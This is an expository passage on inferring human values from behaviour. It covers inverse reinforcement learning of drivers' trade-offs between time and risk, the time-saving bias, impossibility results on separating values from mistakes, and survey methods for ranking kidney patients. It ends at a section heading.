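Inverse reinforcement learning extends this kind of inference to many attributes and to every moment of a trip. The engineer first lists *features*, the attributes measured at each moment, such as speed, distance to the car ahead and sharpness of braking. The reward is again a weighted sum, so if f(τ) lists each feature's total over a trip τ, the trip's utility is

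G(τ) = w₁f₁(τ) + w₂f₂(τ) + … = w · f(τ)

The weights w are unknown, and the ratio of any two is an exchange rate. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), most algorithms find the weights by repeating two steps. Typically, the program works out how a car would drive under the current weights, then adjusts them to bring that driving closer to the recorded driving.

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng used driving as their example of a task where it is hard to write down how to trade off different aims. They noticed that a machine can do as well as a human expert, by the expert's own standards, without finding the weight the expert gives each aim. If the expert's trips and the machine's trips both average 0.9 hours and two hard brakings, they get the same average score whatever the weights are. With weights of −1 per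 hour and −0.1 per hard braking, for instance, both score −1.1.

Their algorithm keeps a list of policies, starting with an arbitrary one. It finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy on the list by the widest margin, trains a new policy to do as well as possible under those weights, and adds it to the list. It repeats these steps until no weights give the expert more than a tiny advantage. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) reports that the method learned different driving styles on a simulated highway.

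The guarantee covers only performance. Abbeel and Ng say that the method may never recover the expert's own reward function. The guarantee is acceptable for a car that will drive on the same kind of road as the expert, but it is of little use to someone who wants to know V.

### Drivers who vary

Matching totals leaves open how often the driver should make each particular choice. Ziebart and colleagues proposed an answer in 2008, the *maximum-entropy* version of inverse reinforcement learning. It looks for probabilities over trips that reproduce the driver's average feature totals and are otherwise as random as possible. This leads to the formula

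P(τ) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w · f(τ′))

and the sum runs over every trip τ′ that the driver could have made. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two trips with equal scores are equally likely, and a trip that scores one point more is about 2.7 times as likely. The formula is one version of noisy rationality, since better trips are more common but worse ones still happen.

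The program chooses the weights that make the recorded trips as probable as possible. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the rule for improving them. For each feature, the program raises the weight if the driver's total is higher than the total the model expects under the current weights, and lowers it if the driver's total is lower.

The invented driver can show how this works. Suppose an observer has recorded 100 of her trips.

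| Speed (km/h) | Minutes | Added risk of death (per ten million) | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| 110 | 54.5 | 1 | 60 |
| 120 | 50 | 3 | 20 |

With both weights at zero, the model predicts that she will use the three speeds equally often, for an average trip of 54.85 minutes and 1.33 units of risk. Her actual averages are lower, at 54.73 minutes and 1.2 units, so the program makes both weights negative and recalculates until the model's averages equal hers. The resulting weights are −0.52 per minute and −1.73 per unit of risk. Dividing the risk weight by the time weight gives 3.33 minutes per one-in-ten-million risk, so V is about 556,000 hours.

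If she had driven at 110 on 80 trips and at each of the other speeds on 10, the weights would be −0.98 and −3.27. They are larger in magnitude because she is more consistent, but their ratio is the same, so V is too.

The method gives a single number, rather than the range implied by her usual choice of 110, only because she sometimes drove at other speeds. The formula treats those trips as random lapses, but she may have driven at 120 when she was late and at 100 with a child in the car. In that case she has several exchange rates, and 556,000 describes none of them.

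Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to routes, using GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by Yellow Cab taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The features described each stretch of road, including its type, speed limit and number of lanes. Because the weights applied to these features rather than to particular roads, the model could also suggest routes through places where a driver had never been. Its suggestions included some of the cab drivers' tricks for avoiding traffic.

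### Learned driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

Unlike routes through a city, a car's possible movements over the next few seconds can't be counted, so recent systems replace the sum in Z with something manageable. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) has a planner generate a limited set of candidate movements at each moment and treats the one nearest to what the human did as the human's choice. The formula then gives the probability of choosing that candidate over the others. Weights can't change sign during fitting, so the fit can't show that a driver enjoys something the designers listed as undesirable. The method also can't count a movement as rejected if the planner never generated it.

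There are often only a few features. *An Intention-driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-traffic Environment* (2025) uses three to predict how nearby vehicles will move. Efficiency is the vehicle's speed, safety is a penalty for following too closely, and comfort is a penalty for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The model learns the weights, but a person chose to define safety by following distance.

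*GoIRL* (2025) replaces the weighted sum with a neural network that uses the traffic scene to assign a reward to each cell of a grid laid over the road. Training adjusts the network so that the predicted vehicle visits each cell about as often as the recorded vehicles do. This can capture preferences that no weighted sum would fit, but it leaves no weight for time or safety that people could inspect and dispute. Adversarial methods train one network to distinguish recorded driving from generated driving and derive the reward from what it learns. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes an adversarial method designed to learn a reward that still works in environments that respond differently to the same actions.

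*TreeIRL* (2025) uses a learned reward to plan the car's own driving. A search proposes paths, and a scorer trained by inverse reinforcement learning picks among them. Most of the planners in its tests had comparable safety and progress. Most were also about equally close to the human expert's driving, except for a simple car-following formula and a planner trained by self-play. An older planner, DriveIRL, was safer and more human-like than TreeIRL when it used a filter that removes apparently unsafe paths before scoring, but its ride was much less comfortable.

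The filter matters for the question of exchange rates because it, rather than the learned weights, makes some of the decisions about danger. This is reasonable because the recordings DriveIRL learned from probably contain no serious crash. They cover more than 500 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas, or about 20,000 km if the average speed was 40 km/h, and even American drivers aged 16 and 17 average roughly 75,000 km between reported collisions. The recordings can show how much time an expert gives up to keep another metre from the car ahead, but converting that into hours per life requires knowing how many deaths the extra metre prevents. Ashenfelter and Greenstone had coarse data on speed, but they also had data on the number of deaths.

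### Learning what serves a value

A weight on "safety" or "sustainability" means little without a definition of what counts as safe or sustainable. The method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learns both the weights and the definitions. Its *grounding function* scores how well each trip serves each value.

They illustrate this with two routes. A short route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, because congestion wastes fuel. A motorway route takes longer but uses less fuel, and scores −2.1 for efficiency and −1.2 for sustainability. A traveller who gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1 values the city route at −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4. She takes the motorway, even though it is less efficient and she gives efficiency twice the weight. The weights depend on the units of the two scores, so a statement such as "this person cares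 twice as much about time as about fuel" has no meaning unless those units are given.

The machine first learns the grounding. Experts compare two trips on one value at a time and say how much better one serves it, as a number y between 0 and 1. If the trips' scores are A and A′, then y = exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(A′)). An answer of 0.5 means that the trips are equally good, and 0.73 means that the first scores one point higher. The experts give numbers rather than just a ranking because the scores will later be added to scores for other values, so the distances between them matter. The machine would learn even less from observing ordinary choices. If people always choose option A over B and C, it cannot tell from their behaviour whether B is better than C.

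The second stage keeps the grounding fixed and uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to find each person's weights from their trips. In a simulation of firefighters who balance good professional practice against saving as many people as possible, the method recovered the weights to within about 0.002. Its predictions of which of two courses of action an agent would prefer were correct more than 99% of the time.

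In the simulated network of 714 stretches of road, the learned agents chose the same routes as the originals, apart from ties, but some of the learned weights were wrong. One agent's true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, and the method estimated about 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save time in this network also tend to save fuel, so either concern would explain the same routes. Someone reading the learned weights would wrongly conclude that this agent cared about the environment.

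Conditions were also easier than they would be with real people, because the agents were simulated and chose entirely by their values, and the algorithm had access to their complete policies instead of a sample of trips. The method also assumes that people agree on what serves each value and differ only in how much weight they give each one. That is plausible for fuel consumption but less so for fairness, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work.

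### Risk to others and fear of fines

So far V has stood for the driver's own life, or for the lives a state's voters were willing to risk. In *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, van Benthem (2015) measured how much the optimal limit depends on whose costs are counted. He studied California, Oregon and Washington, where raising the limit by 10 mph increased speeds by 3 to 4 mph and fatal accidents by 34 to 60%. Air pollution near the affected roads also rose, and fetal death rates there were 9% higher.

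A driver who counts only private costs gains by going faster if they value their life at $6.0 million or less. With everyone's costs included, the higher speed limit is worthwhile only if a life is worth less than about $0.9 million, or $2.0 million without the uncertain effects on adult health. The total costs were two to seven times the benefits. Many drivers could therefore place an ordinary value on life, choose their speed rationally, and still impose a large net loss on others.

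Psychologists use the term *social value orientation* for a person's relatively stable preference for how to divide outcomes between themselves and others. It can describe how much weight a driver gives to other people. It is usually written as an angle α, and a person's reward is cos α times their own outcome plus sin α times the other person's. At 0° only their own outcome counts, and at 45° both count equally. *SocialTraj* (2025) uses the maximum-entropy formula to infer α from a vehicle's path and revises its estimate as the vehicle moves.

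Merging and turning across traffic are good situations for observing how drivers weigh their own interests against other people's, because giving way delays one driver and benefits another. Kalantari and colleagues report earlier work in which including the angle that represents this trade-off cut errors in predicting vehicles' paths by up to 25% in such situations. Speed on an open road is far less informative, because slowing down protects both the driver and everyone else, so an observer can't tell whose safety the driver had in mind.

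*Social values behind the wheel* (Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2026) suggests that concern for others has no uniform effect on speed either. Drivers surveyed in the West Midlands, Athens and Valencia looked at pictures of urban roads and said how likely they would be to exceed the limit. In the West Midlands, drivers with more concern for others responded more to traffic and road design, and their risky driving habits predicted their stated speeding less well. In Athens, greater concern for others mainly strengthened the link between a tendency to speed and stated speeding. The evidence from Valencia was patchier. The drivers were describing imagined trips, and actual speeds might show a clearer pattern, but a fixed conversion from speed to concern for others looks unlikely to work.

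Enforcement can mislead an observer. In the same survey, the association between speed cameras and lower stated speeding in Athens was stronger among older drivers. Someone who recorded real speeds near cameras there, but left the cameras out of the features, might conclude that older drivers value safety more, when the difference was partly their response to the cameras. Wolff's figures show that fines can matter even on an empty rural road. Tickets cost the average driver about 11.5 cents per hour of driving, and allowing for them raised the estimated value of time by $1.17 an hour. A self-driving car trained to treat fear of fines as fear of crashes would be too cautious where the cameras had been, and possibly too fast elsewhere.

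### Whether passengers want their own style

Many designers assume that if a car learns exactly how its owner trades time against risk and comfort, the owner will want to be driven that way. *STAGE* (2026) starts from the expectation that people will want self-driving cars to follow their users' driving habits closely. It learns to place a user's driving on a single scale of style, partly from comparisons between pairs of drives. Written rules make some of these comparisons to save human effort. The user can later enter a different value on the scale, so the car need not follow the old habit.

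*Drive My Way* (2026) adapts a driving model to a person's long-term preferences and immediate instructions. In one of its user studies, people watched short clips of the car driving under conservative, neutral and aggressive instructions and judged whether the behaviour matched the instruction. The system did better than two others. This shows that viewers can recognise a driving style they were told to look for, but not that they would want to ride in the car.

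*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) questions the shared assumption that drivers prefer their own manual style when the car is driving. It argues that nobody has confirmed this, and that researchers in most earlier projects never asked drivers. They measured success by how closely the car imitated the person, so a car could score perfectly and still displease its owner. People might want a different style as passengers because a driver knows when she is about to brake and a passenger does not. Someone who hurries at the wheel may also be content to arrive later if she can read on the way.

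The system in that study learns from what people do while the car drives. When the driver overrides the car's speed on an open stretch of road, the system adjusts its speed for that location, and the drivers then judge the result. Earlier work had found that most interventions happen on open road, but previous attempts at personalisation had focused on following the car ahead. An intervention is better evidence of what a person wants from an automated car than years of her own driving. However, the system learns nothing from moments when she was uneasy but did nothing, or from people outside the car, who cannot intervene.

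## Telling values apart from mistakes

A driver who speeds up from 30 to 40 km/h cuts a 10 km trip from 20 minutes to 15. Speeding up from 100 to 130 km/h cuts it only from 6 minutes to 4.6. Psychologists have found that people overestimate the time they gain by speeding up from an already high speed and underestimate the gain from a low one. They call this error the *time-saving bias*.

This matters here because the methods for inferring V from behaviour assume that drivers know how much time they save. Suppose a driver believes that speeding up from 100 to 130 saves 4 minutes, just enough, he thinks, to make up for the added danger. It actually saves about 1.4 minutes. An observer who assumes that the driver knows this will overstate the value he puts on a minute by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.385, or almost three, and understate V by the same factor. A self-driving car that used the result would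 take a risk to save 1.4 minutes that the driver would take only to save 4.

### How drivers misjudge the time they save

The true gain over a distance D is

time gained = D × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) = D × (v₂ − v₁) ÷ (v₁ × v₂)

where v₁ is the original speed and v₂ the higher one. The psychologist Ola Svenson found in 1970 that people's intuitive estimates follow a different formula, which Eriksson, Svenson and Eriksson (2013), in *The time-saving bias*, give in essence as

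time gained = k × Dᵉ × (v₂ − v₁) ÷ v₂

with constants k and e fitted to people's answers. The original speed has dropped out of the denominator. For a trip of a given length, the ratio of the estimate to the true gain therefore rises in proportion to the original speed, and is more than three times as high at 100 km/h as at 30. By this formula the two steps in the example should look almost equally worthwhile, although the slower one saves 3.6 times as much.

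In a later experiment, Svenson asked people which of two road improvements would cut average journey times more. They chose raising the average speed from 70 to 110 km/h over raising it from 30 to 40, though over 10 km the first saves about 3 minutes and the second 5. Peer reported in 2010 that drivers on an imagined 20 km trip at 40 km/h expected to save about 15% less time by speeding up than they would. Those with the strongest bias also said they would need much higher speeds to arrive on time. Professional experience reduces the error but does not remove it. When Peer and Solomon questioned people during real journeys in slow city traffic, taxi drivers overestimated the savings less than other drivers did.

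Eriksson and colleagues tested whether the bias persists when people actually drive. They put 12 drivers in a simulator with a speedometer but no information about time or distance. Each drove 8.5 km at 30 km/h, then drove it again and tried to arrive exactly three minutes sooner. Each did the same over 28.3 km at 100 km/h.

| Original speed (km/h) | Average speed needed | Average speed driven | Minutes gained | Minutes drivers thought they had gained |
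|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 36.4 | 45.5 | 6.14 | 3.56 |
| 100 | 121.5 | 113.5 | 2.21 | 3.25 |

The drivers judged their average speeds accurately, so their mistake must have been in converting speed into time. If people misjudge everyday trips by as much, an observer who assumes their beliefs are correct will underestimate how much they value their time by 42% at the low speed and overestimate it by 47% at the high speed. To this observer, the same person will seem to value a minute 2.5 times as much on the motorway as in town.

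The simulator study tested only twelve people, and real drivers can look at a clock. Still, an error of this size would change published estimates. If Wolff's motorway drivers overestimated the time they lost by slowing down as much as the simulator drivers overestimated their gain from 100 km/h, his basic figure of $10.02 an hour would fall to about $6.80.

### Any reward fits some planner

A man driving at 130 may value his time highly and know the arithmetic, or he may value it moderately and get the arithmetic wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this problem is. They split a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which stands for everything that turns wishes into actions, including false beliefs, habits and lapses. The person's policy π is what the planner produces from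 the reward:

p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is simple, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. The driver's behaviour is therefore compatible with loving danger, hating it, or caring only about the colour of his car.

Ng and Russell had already found that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, but they assumed a perfectly rational person. Watching such a person in enough different environments removes most of the ambiguity. Further observation doesn't help when the person may be irrational, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. A machine that assumes nothing about how the person's values lead to actions also has no safe course of action. Whatever it does,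 there is a reward function under which its shortfall from the best result is at least half the largest possible.

When too many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Such a program can always compute the policy by running the planner on the reward, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. Three absurd explanations come close to that minimum, since each consists of the policy plus a line or two of code. Here they are for the speeding driver, with what a machine would do if it pursued the reward:

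| What the driver wants | How he chooses | What the machine would do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: every outcome scores 0 | A fixed rule makes him drive as he does | Anything at all |
| To do, at each moment, exactly what he does | He takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Copy him, mistakes included |
| To avoid, at each moment, exactly what he does | He takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Anything except what he does |

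Simplicity can't distinguish a sensible explanation from one with the opposite values either. Most people would say that this driver wants to arrive soon and unhurt, and overestimates the time he saves. But he would behave identically if he wanted to arrive late and injured and his planner reversed that reward before planning. The program for this second explanation is only slightly longer, because it adds little more than a minus sign.

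Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complicated than the absurd ones. A full account of someone's biases must specify how strong each one is and when it operates. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person may change their mind. The conjecture is plausible, but the mirror-image argument doesn't depend on it. Both arguments depend on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single character. But in any ordinary language, reversing a sign takes little code.

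### The assumptions that fill the gap

To tell values apart from mistakes, an observer needs assumptions about what people want, or about what counts as approximately rational, that can't be learned from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. People must already share many of them, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. In the driver's case, an observer might assume that a crash is bad for him and that a choice based on a miscalculation is a mistake.

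One possible source of such assumptions is the way a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that loses only if he has one unlikely pair of cards. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money and believe, from the odds, that she will, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. These rewards are exact opposites. Someone who could see how she judged her chances could tell which reward she wanted, but only if they already knew which parts of her thinking represented the cards and which represented Bob.

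The absurd explanations do little harm in practice because engineers exclude them from the start. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, for example, assumes a noisily rational planner. That assumption and a short list of features, such as time and risk, together rule out every row of the table and the mirror image.

The result is more troubling for explanations that engineers do take seriously. Noisy rationality treats errors as random, but the time-saving bias pushes in the same direction on every motorway trip, so collecting more recordings will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong V. Unlike a wrong theory in physics, which usually makes a false prediction sooner or later, a wrong division of behaviour into values and mistakes can predict behaviour perfectly for ever and still cause harm when a machine acts on those values.

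An observer could ask the driver how many minutes he thinks he is saving. Strictly, the theorem covers his answer too, since answering is behaviour. But it is much easier to accept that people usually report their beliefs about journey times honestly than that those beliefs are correct. The simulator study contradicts the second assumption. The impossibility result rules out inference without assumptions, but observers can still choose better assumptions.

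### What uncertain decisions reveal

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, identified a kind of choice for which fairly modest assumptions are enough. They analyse *inverse decision theory*, which uses a person's yes-or-no decisions to infer how bad they consider each kind of error. Suppose a driver sees a shape beside a parked van and must either brake or carry on. She can stop for nothing, or she can fail to stop for a pedestrian. Let correct decisions cost nothing, and scale the other costs so that a needless stop costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. If the probability of a pedestrian is q, the average costs are

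braking: (1 − q) × c

carrying on: q × (1 − c)

Braking is at least as good as not braking when c − qc ≤ q − qc, which simplifies to q ≥ c. So she should brake as soon as the probability reaches c, and an observer can find c by finding the probability at which she starts to brake.

If a driver brakes once a pedestrian is 2% likely, c is 0.02, and she considers a miss 0.98 ÷ 0.02 = 49 times as bad as a needless stop. In a hundred moments at that 2% likelihood, always braking would mean 98 needless stops and never braking would mean two misses, which she considers equally bad.

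Obvious decisions provide no information about c. When a pedestrian is in plain view, or the road is plainly empty, everyone who dislikes both errors does the same thing, whether they think a miss is five times or 5,000 times as bad as the other error. Laidlaw and Russell proved that no method can estimate c with useful precision from such decisions alone, however many it has.

They also worked out how many uncertain decisions are enough. To estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is sufficient to observe

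m ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (p × ε)

decisions, where p × ε is the share of decisions whose probability q falls within ε above c, and also the share that falls within ε below it. The observer needs to see at least one close call on each side. Suppose we want to know the driver's c to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence. This would place the ratio between about 39 and 66. If 1% of her decisions fall in each half of the range, 369 decisions are enough. If only one in 100,000 does, it takes about 369,000. No method can improve on the formula by more than a constant factor.

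The people observed don't have to make perfect decisions. Laidlaw and Russell consider an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack using only blood pressure and heart rate. An observer who knows this can calculate the probability of a heart attack from those two measurements alone, and the same formula applies. An observer who doesn't know which information the doctor uses can still find c under a further technical condition, but the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so ten times the precision takes roughly a hundred times as many decisions. If the observer knows only that the doctor's decisions are close to optimal, even unlimited data won't determine c.

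This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Laidlaw and Russell do make normative assumptions. They assume that a correct decision is always better than a wrong one, which rules out the mirror image, and that people do as well as they can with the information they use. Few would object to the first assumption, but the second is more doubtful. The observer also has to know q. If the driver brakes when she believes there is a 2% chance of a pedestrian, but the true chance is 0.5%, an observer who uses the true figure will wrongly conclude that she considers a miss 199 times as bad as a needless stop.

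The threshold rule also treats braking as a single decision. Suppose a needless stop costs 10 seconds and a quarter of misses would be fatal. A ratio of 49 would then mean that the driver values a pedestrian's life at 49 × 10 ÷ 0.25 = 1,960 seconds, or 33 minutes of her time. Hardly anyone values a life so little. A real driver eases off at a much lower probability, looks again, and brakes hard if the shape moves, so the point at which she brakes hard is weak evidence of her values by itself. Laidlaw and Russell leave sequences of decisions to later work.

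Comparing thresholds may be more reliable than interpreting one alone. One suggested test is whether a doctor applies the same c to patients with and without insurance. A driver who brakes at a 2% probability for children and 5% for adults treats failing to brake for a child as 49 times as bad as a needless stop, and failing to brake for an adult as 19 times as bad. Even if both ratios are wrong, the difference between them may be informative, provided she misjudges the two probabilities in the same way.

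### Learning the mistakes along with the values

Another approach is to build systematic mistakes into the model of the person. For the speeding driver, this would mean calculating V from the minutes he thinks he saves, perhaps using Svenson's formula.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested how much such corrections help by simulating people who each had one known flaw. Some were too optimistic, some overestimated their control over events, and some looked only a few steps ahead. Simulation let the researchers compare the inferred rewards with the true ones. Treating a flawed person as noisily rational could give worse results than not learning from their behaviour at all. But a learner that assumed the right type of flaw often did much better, even when its estimate of the severity was wrong.

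They also found that a flawed person can reveal more about their preferences than a rational one. In their driving simulation, a car had to merge between two others, and the learner had to infer which of four sets of preferences the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever her preferences, so the learner gave the true set a probability of about 25%, no better than guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and the learner gave her true set a probability of about 50%. This result depended on giving the learner the exact number of steps she planned ahead, which an observer of real drivers would not know.

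A learner can try to infer the flaw from the same data as the values. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes Gong and Zhang's method for inferring a person's false beliefs about how the world works together with their reward function. Shah and colleagues made a more ambitious attempt to learn people's biases in general from their behaviour on similar tasks, but concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge, as Hong, Bhatia and Dragan report in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gives a reason to expect this difficulty.

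Most of this work assumes that a person's policy stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead infers the reward function of someone who is still learning, such as a new driver. Treating a new driver's late braking as deliberate would mean mistaking her inexperience for recklessness.

Similar problems arise when language models are trained on people's choices between answers. Some methods rely less on those choices when bias is likely. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that this also discards judgements from people who avoided the bias, and instead proposes adjusting the assumed level of rationality for each response.

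### How far a slightly wrong model misleads

No model of a person will be exactly right, and Hong and colleagues proved that even small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred values. For any set of recorded actions on a continuous scale, such as steering angles, they could construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The construction is contrived, because this person deviates from the model at precisely the recorded actions.

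Under a further condition, Hong and colleagues proved a more encouraging result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/k) × average gap between real and assumed behaviour

Here k is a positive constant, and the gap is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Halving the gap halves the guaranteed limit on the squared error. Roughly, the condition requires that as the weight on some goal increases, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. A simple navigation problem violates this condition, even though it sounds natural.

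They also tested the idea on ten people playing a game where they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then inferred the pad's position from how the program played. They repeated the inference with different models of the player, ranging from a near-perfect player to the program itself. The closer the model was to the program, the smaller the error in the pad's inferred position.

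Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between reward functions, because two functions can be close together yet rank policies in opposite orders, as with weights of +0.001 and −0.001 on safety. They use a measure based on the ranking of policies, and prove that the slightest error about how much people discount later rewards, or about how actions lead to outcomes, can produce a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) predicts that this holds for most models of behaviour.

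The hints described earlier, which reward a car only for changes in a potential Φ, show why. If each step counts for a fraction γ of the step before, hints worth γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(present situation) don't affect behaviour, however large Φ is, so the data can't exclude a reward function that contains enormous hints. But the hints cancel out only if γ is right. If the learner assumes 0.991 and the true value is 0.990, each step leaves a remainder of 0.001 × Φ. If Φ is one million on the hard shoulder and zero elsewhere, the learned reward would give 1,000 points for every step spent there.

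Misjudging the amount of randomness in people's choices does not cause this kind of damage. In the previous section's example, a more consistent driver had larger weights but the same V.

These theorems describe what can go wrong when any reward function is allowed. A weighted sum of speed, following distance and jerk cannot include a hidden reward for driving on the hard shoulder, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might help, as long as the true one remains among them. Hong and colleagues tested problems with only one unknown number, where such hidden rewards could not arise. Better models of people therefore probably lead to better estimates when a person has chosen a few sensible features, but there is much less reason to expect this when a neural network such as GoIRL's can assign any reward to any place.

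An observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because she effectively cannot judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme cases, such errors push the robot towards the opposite of the true reward. Similarly, a driver may stay behind a lorry because a car in the next lane stops her overtaking. If the recording omits that car, she will seem to like driving slowly.

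### Testing a belief by changing what the person sees

Watching a person's choices may never be enough to tell whether they are biased or are unbiased but in different circumstances. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated users who repeatedly choose among options that either succeed or fail. If an option succeeds 80% of the time but a user notices only three in four of its successes, he will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 60% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which user it is, and the classifiers trained in the study were right 50% of the time. An observer who also saw the real outcomes could learn to tell the two users apart.

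*Confirmation bias*, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, is easier to expose. Biechy and colleagues made an option fail repeatedly. Unbiased users gave it up, while biased users kept choosing it, and after 16 failures the two groups behaved almost completely differently. The experiment involved no real people. Biechy and colleagues say that so many failures would be far too disruptive in practice and that nobody should fabricate outcomes.

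Eriksson and colleagues suggest studying whether information in the car could correct the time-saving bias. A display might show the driver that going at 130 km/h instead of 100 will save him 1.4 minutes over the next 10 km. If he slows down, his earlier speed was probably a mistake by his own standards. If he doesn't, he may value those minutes highly or enjoy driving fast, and the easiest way to find out is to ask him.

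## Asking people to choose between cases and fitting a model

A driver may misjudge both the time he saves and the risk he takes, but a survey can tell people both figures. Suppose a city's driverless taxis make ten million trips a year, and a faster setting would shorten the average trip by one minute but cause one more death each year. Someone who chooses the faster setting knowingly accepts a death in exchange for about 167,000 hours of passengers' time. Their V for other people's lives is therefore at most 167,000 hours.

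Much of the work on such surveys concerns who should receive a donated organ. More than 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for one, so somebody has to rank the patients, and the public has never had to do it. The investigator chooses attributes, writes cases, picks the questions, fits weights to the answers and tests the weights on choices that weren't used in the fitting.

### Attributes and cases

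In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors with one another. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) began by asking 100 people online which attributes of a patient should count. Each person named four that a kidney policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Participants named age 80 times as something to take into account and 10 times as something not to. The corresponding counts were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, 44 and 9 for general health, and 18 and 5 for dependants.

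The researchers kept the top three. Their instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably helped it rank first. People answering an open question also list only what comes to mind, so more of them might have endorsed dependants if asked directly.

Each attribute then had two levels. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk once a month or five times a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. That makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs, few enough for all 289 participants in a second survey to judge every pair. Five attributes with ten levels each would make 100,000 patients and about five billion pairs, so larger surveys have to use a sample of the pairs.

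The investigator can give heavy drinkers a good prognosis as often as a bad one, so the two attributes need not be correlated the way time and fuel were on the simulated roads. The choices need to be presented carefully. Freedman and colleagues reversed the order of the two patients for half the participants. The survey in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* used driving because lay people understand its trade-offs. It avoided labels such as "first" and "left" and asked for a reason and a confidence level with every answer.

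### From answers to weights

The usual way to turn choices into weights is the *Bradley-Terry model*, from 1952. With a linear utility it reads

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[U(A) − U(B)])), where U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the patient's attributes. This is the maximum-entropy formula from inverse reinforcement learning, restricted to two options. Rearranging it gives the difference in utility from the share P who choose A:

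U(A) − U(B) = ln[P / (1 − P)]

Suppose 75% of people favour a patient who would gain ten more years of life than another, all else equal. Then ten years are worth ln(0.75 ÷ 0.25) = 1.10 units of utility, or 0.110 per year. If 62% favour a patient with one extra dependant, a dependant is worth ln(0.62 ÷ 0.38) = 0.49 units, which is equivalent to 0.49 ÷ 0.110 ≈ 4.5 years of life.

The model makes predictions that a further survey could check. If one patient would gain five more years and the other has one more dependant, it predicts that 51% of people will choose the first. If one patient would gain ten more years and also has one more dependant, it predicts that 83% will choose that patient. Real surveys usually vary several attributes in each question, and a program fits all the weights at once.

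The exchange rate is much less certain than the percentages make it look. If 100 people answered each question, the margin of error on the estimate of 4.5 years is about four years either way. With 1,000 people per question, it falls to about 1.3 years.

The assumption of linearity can also fail. The model predicts that 90% of people would favour a patient who gains twenty more years. If only 80% do, the second decade adds just 0.29 units, which is about a quarter of what the first added and less than one dependant adds. The figure of 4.5 years then holds only for small differences in life expectancy.

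The percentages also don't show who disagrees with whom. A result of 75% could mean that everybody usually, but not always, chooses the patient who would live longer, or that three quarters of people always choose that patient and the rest never do. The formula treats both cases as noise around one shared set of weights. Fitting the model to each person separately avoids this, but requires asking each person many more questions.

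### Ranking kidney patients

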